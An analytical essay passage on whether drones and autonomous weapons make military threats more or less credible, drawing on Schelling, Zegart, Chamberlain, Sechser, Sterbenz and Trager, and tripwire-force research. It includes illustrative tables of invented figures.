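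In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The warning was serious, but the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and took little notice.

A costly signal works better, because a bluffing government would be unwilling to send it. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped the Cold War theory of deterrence, gave the example of an army that burns the bridge behind it so that it can no longer retreat. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, keeping troops abroad, and making public commitments that a leader would be punished for breaking. Some of these cost money whatever happens next, which political scientists call sinking costs. Others harm the leader only if the leader backs down, which they call tying hands. Costly signals can leave a crisis dangerous, since mobilising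 an army brings war closer. A government may have to risk war to prove that it is not bluffing.

Drones look like poor signals on this theory. A government that would send only machines has shown that it will risk machines.

### The case for cheap threats

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (2014) that a threat to send drones "all day long, with no risk to me" is easy to believe because it is easy to carry out. She accepts that sending soldiers proves a government is willing to start a fight, but doubts that it proves a willingness to keep going, because voters tire of casualties and opponents know it. She thinks drones reduce losses of lives, money and political support. She put the price of an MQ-9 drone at about $12 million, roughly a tenth of the price of an F-22 fighter, and the cost of keeping one American service member in Afghanistan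 at $2.1 million a year.

Zegart later surveyed 259 experienced foreign officers studying at American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. According to Stanford, the results suggested that costly threats are less believable than theorists had assumed, and that drones can show resolve by making a long campaign easier to sustain. The officers gave opinions, and none had to decide whether to give in to a real threat. Zegart was also considering future uncrewed jets that can survive in defended airspace, used against a state that has no armed drones. Few potential targets now fit that description because drones have spread so widely.

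Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued in *Cheap Threats* (2016) that American threats became less effective once using force involved less sacrifice, because they no longer showed that the United States really cared. She studied compellence, which means making an opponent change course rather than hold still. By her count, American threats of this kind succeeded in 55 percent of cases during the Cold War and 25 percent afterwards, when precision weapons, drones, contractors and a volunteer army had reduced the sacrifice involved in using force.

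There are too few cases to support that conclusion. Sechser notes in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* that the comparison rests on 11 cases before the end of the Cold War and eight after it, so the difference in success rates could easily be chance. He also disputes three of the six Cold War successes. For example, there is no evidence that the secret nuclear threat that supposedly ended the Korean War in 1953 reached China. Without those three, the Cold War success rate falls to 27 percent.

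Sechser then asks why anyone would doubt that a country will use force when it has almost nothing to lose by doing so. He argues that stubborn opponents never feared the kind of force that the United States could use at little risk to itself. In 2011 President Obama announced that he would not send ground troops to Libya, so Muammar Gaddafi knew exactly how far the United States would go. On this view, Gaddafi understood the threat, but it was too small to sway him.

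Sechser's explanation also resolves much of the dispute. Cheap weapons make a threat of air strikes easy to believe, but they do not convince the target that an invasion will follow if the strikes fail, so the threat's success depends on how much the target minds being bombed. Serbia gave in to bombing in 1999, while Iran was still fighting months after the attack of February 2026, under far heavier bombing than Zegart's phrase suggests. Iran is a hard case for her argument because it had plenty of drones and had neighbours within their reach.

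Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, use a simple rule to distinguish genuine threats from bluffs. A country means its threat if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the cost of the war. Suppose a strong country has a 90 percent chance of winning something worth $10 billion. If war would cost it $20 billion, the threat is a bluff. If autonomous weapons cut the cost to $2 billion, the threat is genuine, and a small, cheap deployment is enough to show that. A threat over something worth $1 billion would still be a bluff. Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect strong countries to press weak ones over minor issues that they used to leave alone.

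A country that cannot lose may find it harder to convince others through diplomacy, which often works by putting something at risk. It may therefore rely on its reputation for carrying out threats. Because that reputation is worth protecting in its own right, both sides may then have a reason to fight over issues that matter little to either.

Sterbenz and Trager expect less to change between countries that can badly hurt each other at home. Sending cheap robots towards a nuclear power does not show that a government is willing to risk its own cities. They think that as machines take over the ordinary work of war, a willingness to put soldiers in danger will become a stronger signal of resolve than it is today.

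### Soldiers as a tripwire

The best-known signal of that kind is a tripwire force, a small group of troops whose likely deaths in an attack are meant to commit their government to fight. Zegart describes the American troops in West Germany during the Cold War as "deployed to die". They could not have stopped the Soviet army, but an invasion would have killed so many Americans that both Soviet leaders and America's allies expected the United States to go to war.

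In 2021 the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued that small tripwire forces do not reliably deter attacks. They said such forces are too weak to stop an aggressor from seizing territory quickly, and the deaths of a few soldiers do not oblige a government to fight a large war to take it back. Reiter and Poast recommend forces big enough to change the local balance of power. In survey experiments published in 2023, Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward found only weak support for the idea that the deaths of troops in a tripwire force would make Americans much keener to intervene.

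Soldiers' deaths led the United States to withdraw from Somalia and Belgium to withdraw from Rwanda, but when three American soldiers were killed in Jordan in 2024, the United States responded with a wave of air strikes. Much of the research on casualty sensitivity examines how losses reduce support for a war that a country is already fighting. The tripwire theory instead assumes that deaths will make a public that is not at war angry enough to start one. People may well react first with anger and later with weariness, in which case a tripwire could get a government into a war without keeping it there.

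Robots seem badly suited to serving as a tripwire, a force whose loss would draw its country into a war. In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, none of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a strike in return. To illustrate the effect on a guarantee, suppose that defending an ally is worth 6 to its protector, allowing for the chance of failure. The protector defends the ally if its losses from the war would be less than 6 plus the political damage from abandoning the ally.

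| Protector's position (invented figures) | Value of defending | Cost of war | Price of staying out | Defends the ally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No troops there | 6 | 10 | 0 | No (−4 against 0) |
| Soldiers there, and some die | 6 | 10 | 5 | Yes (−4 against −5) |
| Robots there, and some are destroyed | 6 | 10 | 1 | No (−4 against −1) |
| Robots there, and they make the war cheap | 6 | 4 | 1 | Yes (+2 against −1) |

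Losing soldiers makes it painful for the protector to stay out of the war, but losing robots causes too little pain to bring it in. In the last row the protector does fight, but it would fight for a gain of 2 even if it had no garrison to lose, so the loss of robots plays no part in its decision. This is Zegart's case. It no longer holds if the attacker can bomb the protector's own cities, because the protector's losses from war then rise back towards 10 whatever it sends to the front.

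A robot garrison could still deter by slowing an invasion long enough for help to arrive, which Reiter and Poast say tripwires cannot do. Many small machines might do this with far fewer people than an armoured brigade would need. The garrison would need mechanics and operators, and if they lived near the border, they would be a small human tripwire themselves. Moving them to safety would make the protector's guarantee less believable.

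A government could also give machines authority to fire back without asking anyone. This resembles Schelling's burned bridge, because the leaders could no longer back down. Sterbenz and Trager raise the possibility that deterrence may come to require weapons that can act even after an attack has destroyed their government. A mistake would do enormous damage. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs reacting to one another sent American share prices plunging. In RAND's 2020 wargame, the speed of autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation. With a tripwire of soldiers, a president can still choose to do nothing after a false alarm.

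### Deterring an attacker whose soldiers are out of reach

A weaker country often deters invasion by threatening to kill many of the invader's soldiers. Those expected deaths are part of the attacker's cost *a*, and sending machines instead of soldiers removes much of that part. The defender can try to replace the lost threat by denial, which means making the attack likely to fail, or by punishment, which means threatening something else the attacker values.

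In the bargaining model, suppose A already holds 0.55 of the prize and war starts only if A demands more. A will demand nothing more if 0.55 is better than the expected result of its best demand, allowing for the risk of war. That expected result is *p* + (*C* − *a*)²/(4*C*), where *C* is 0.4 as before.

| Invented figures | *p* | *a* | Expected result of A's best demand | Does A demand more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
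| A would send soldiers | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.525 | No |
| A would send machines | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.590 | Yes |
| B improves its defences | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.490 | No |
| B threatens something else | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.549 | No, but only just |

Machines turn a stable situation into a dispute. B can restore stability with defences that cut A's chance of victory by ten percentage points or, barely, with a threat of retaliation that adds a tenth of the prize's value to A's costs. Defences also have an advantage that the table leaves out, because they work whether or not B's leaders would carry out a threat, while retaliation deters A only if A believes it will happen.

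In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) advise the American military to use AI for mass, deception, decentralised command and resistance to cyberattacks. This advice should also suit a smaller defender relying on denial against machines, since large numbers of cheap drones can wear down expensive ones and decoys waste the attacker's missiles. Gartzke allows that losing machines may even be enough to stop an attacker that cared little about the issue to begin with, but a determined attacker will replace them.

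In Gartzke's theory, a defender that finds no enemy soldiers on the battlefield has to concede, prolong the conflict, or look for people to hurt elsewhere. He argues that because the attacker has shown that it hates losing its own people, killing a few of its citizens or its allies' citizens may look like the easiest way to make it quit. However, many weaker sides have not done this, and some of those that did hit neighbours had enemy soldiers within reach.

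A country can threaten its enemy's trade or energy supplies even when it has no enemy soldiers within reach. In February 2026, Iran could threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz just as well as if an American army had been massing on its border. The threat did not prevent the American attack. Washington may not have believed it, or may have been willing to accept the disruption, so the failure is weak evidence about whether a similar threat would restrain a more cautious government.

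A defender can also try to put the attacker's soldiers at risk again, as Ukraine did when it struck Rubicon's base in Berdyansk, far behind the front. Drone operators, unlike civilians, are lawful targets. If a defender can show before a war that it has weapons of that range and knows where the operators are, an attacker that sends only machines still has to consider losses among the people who operate them.
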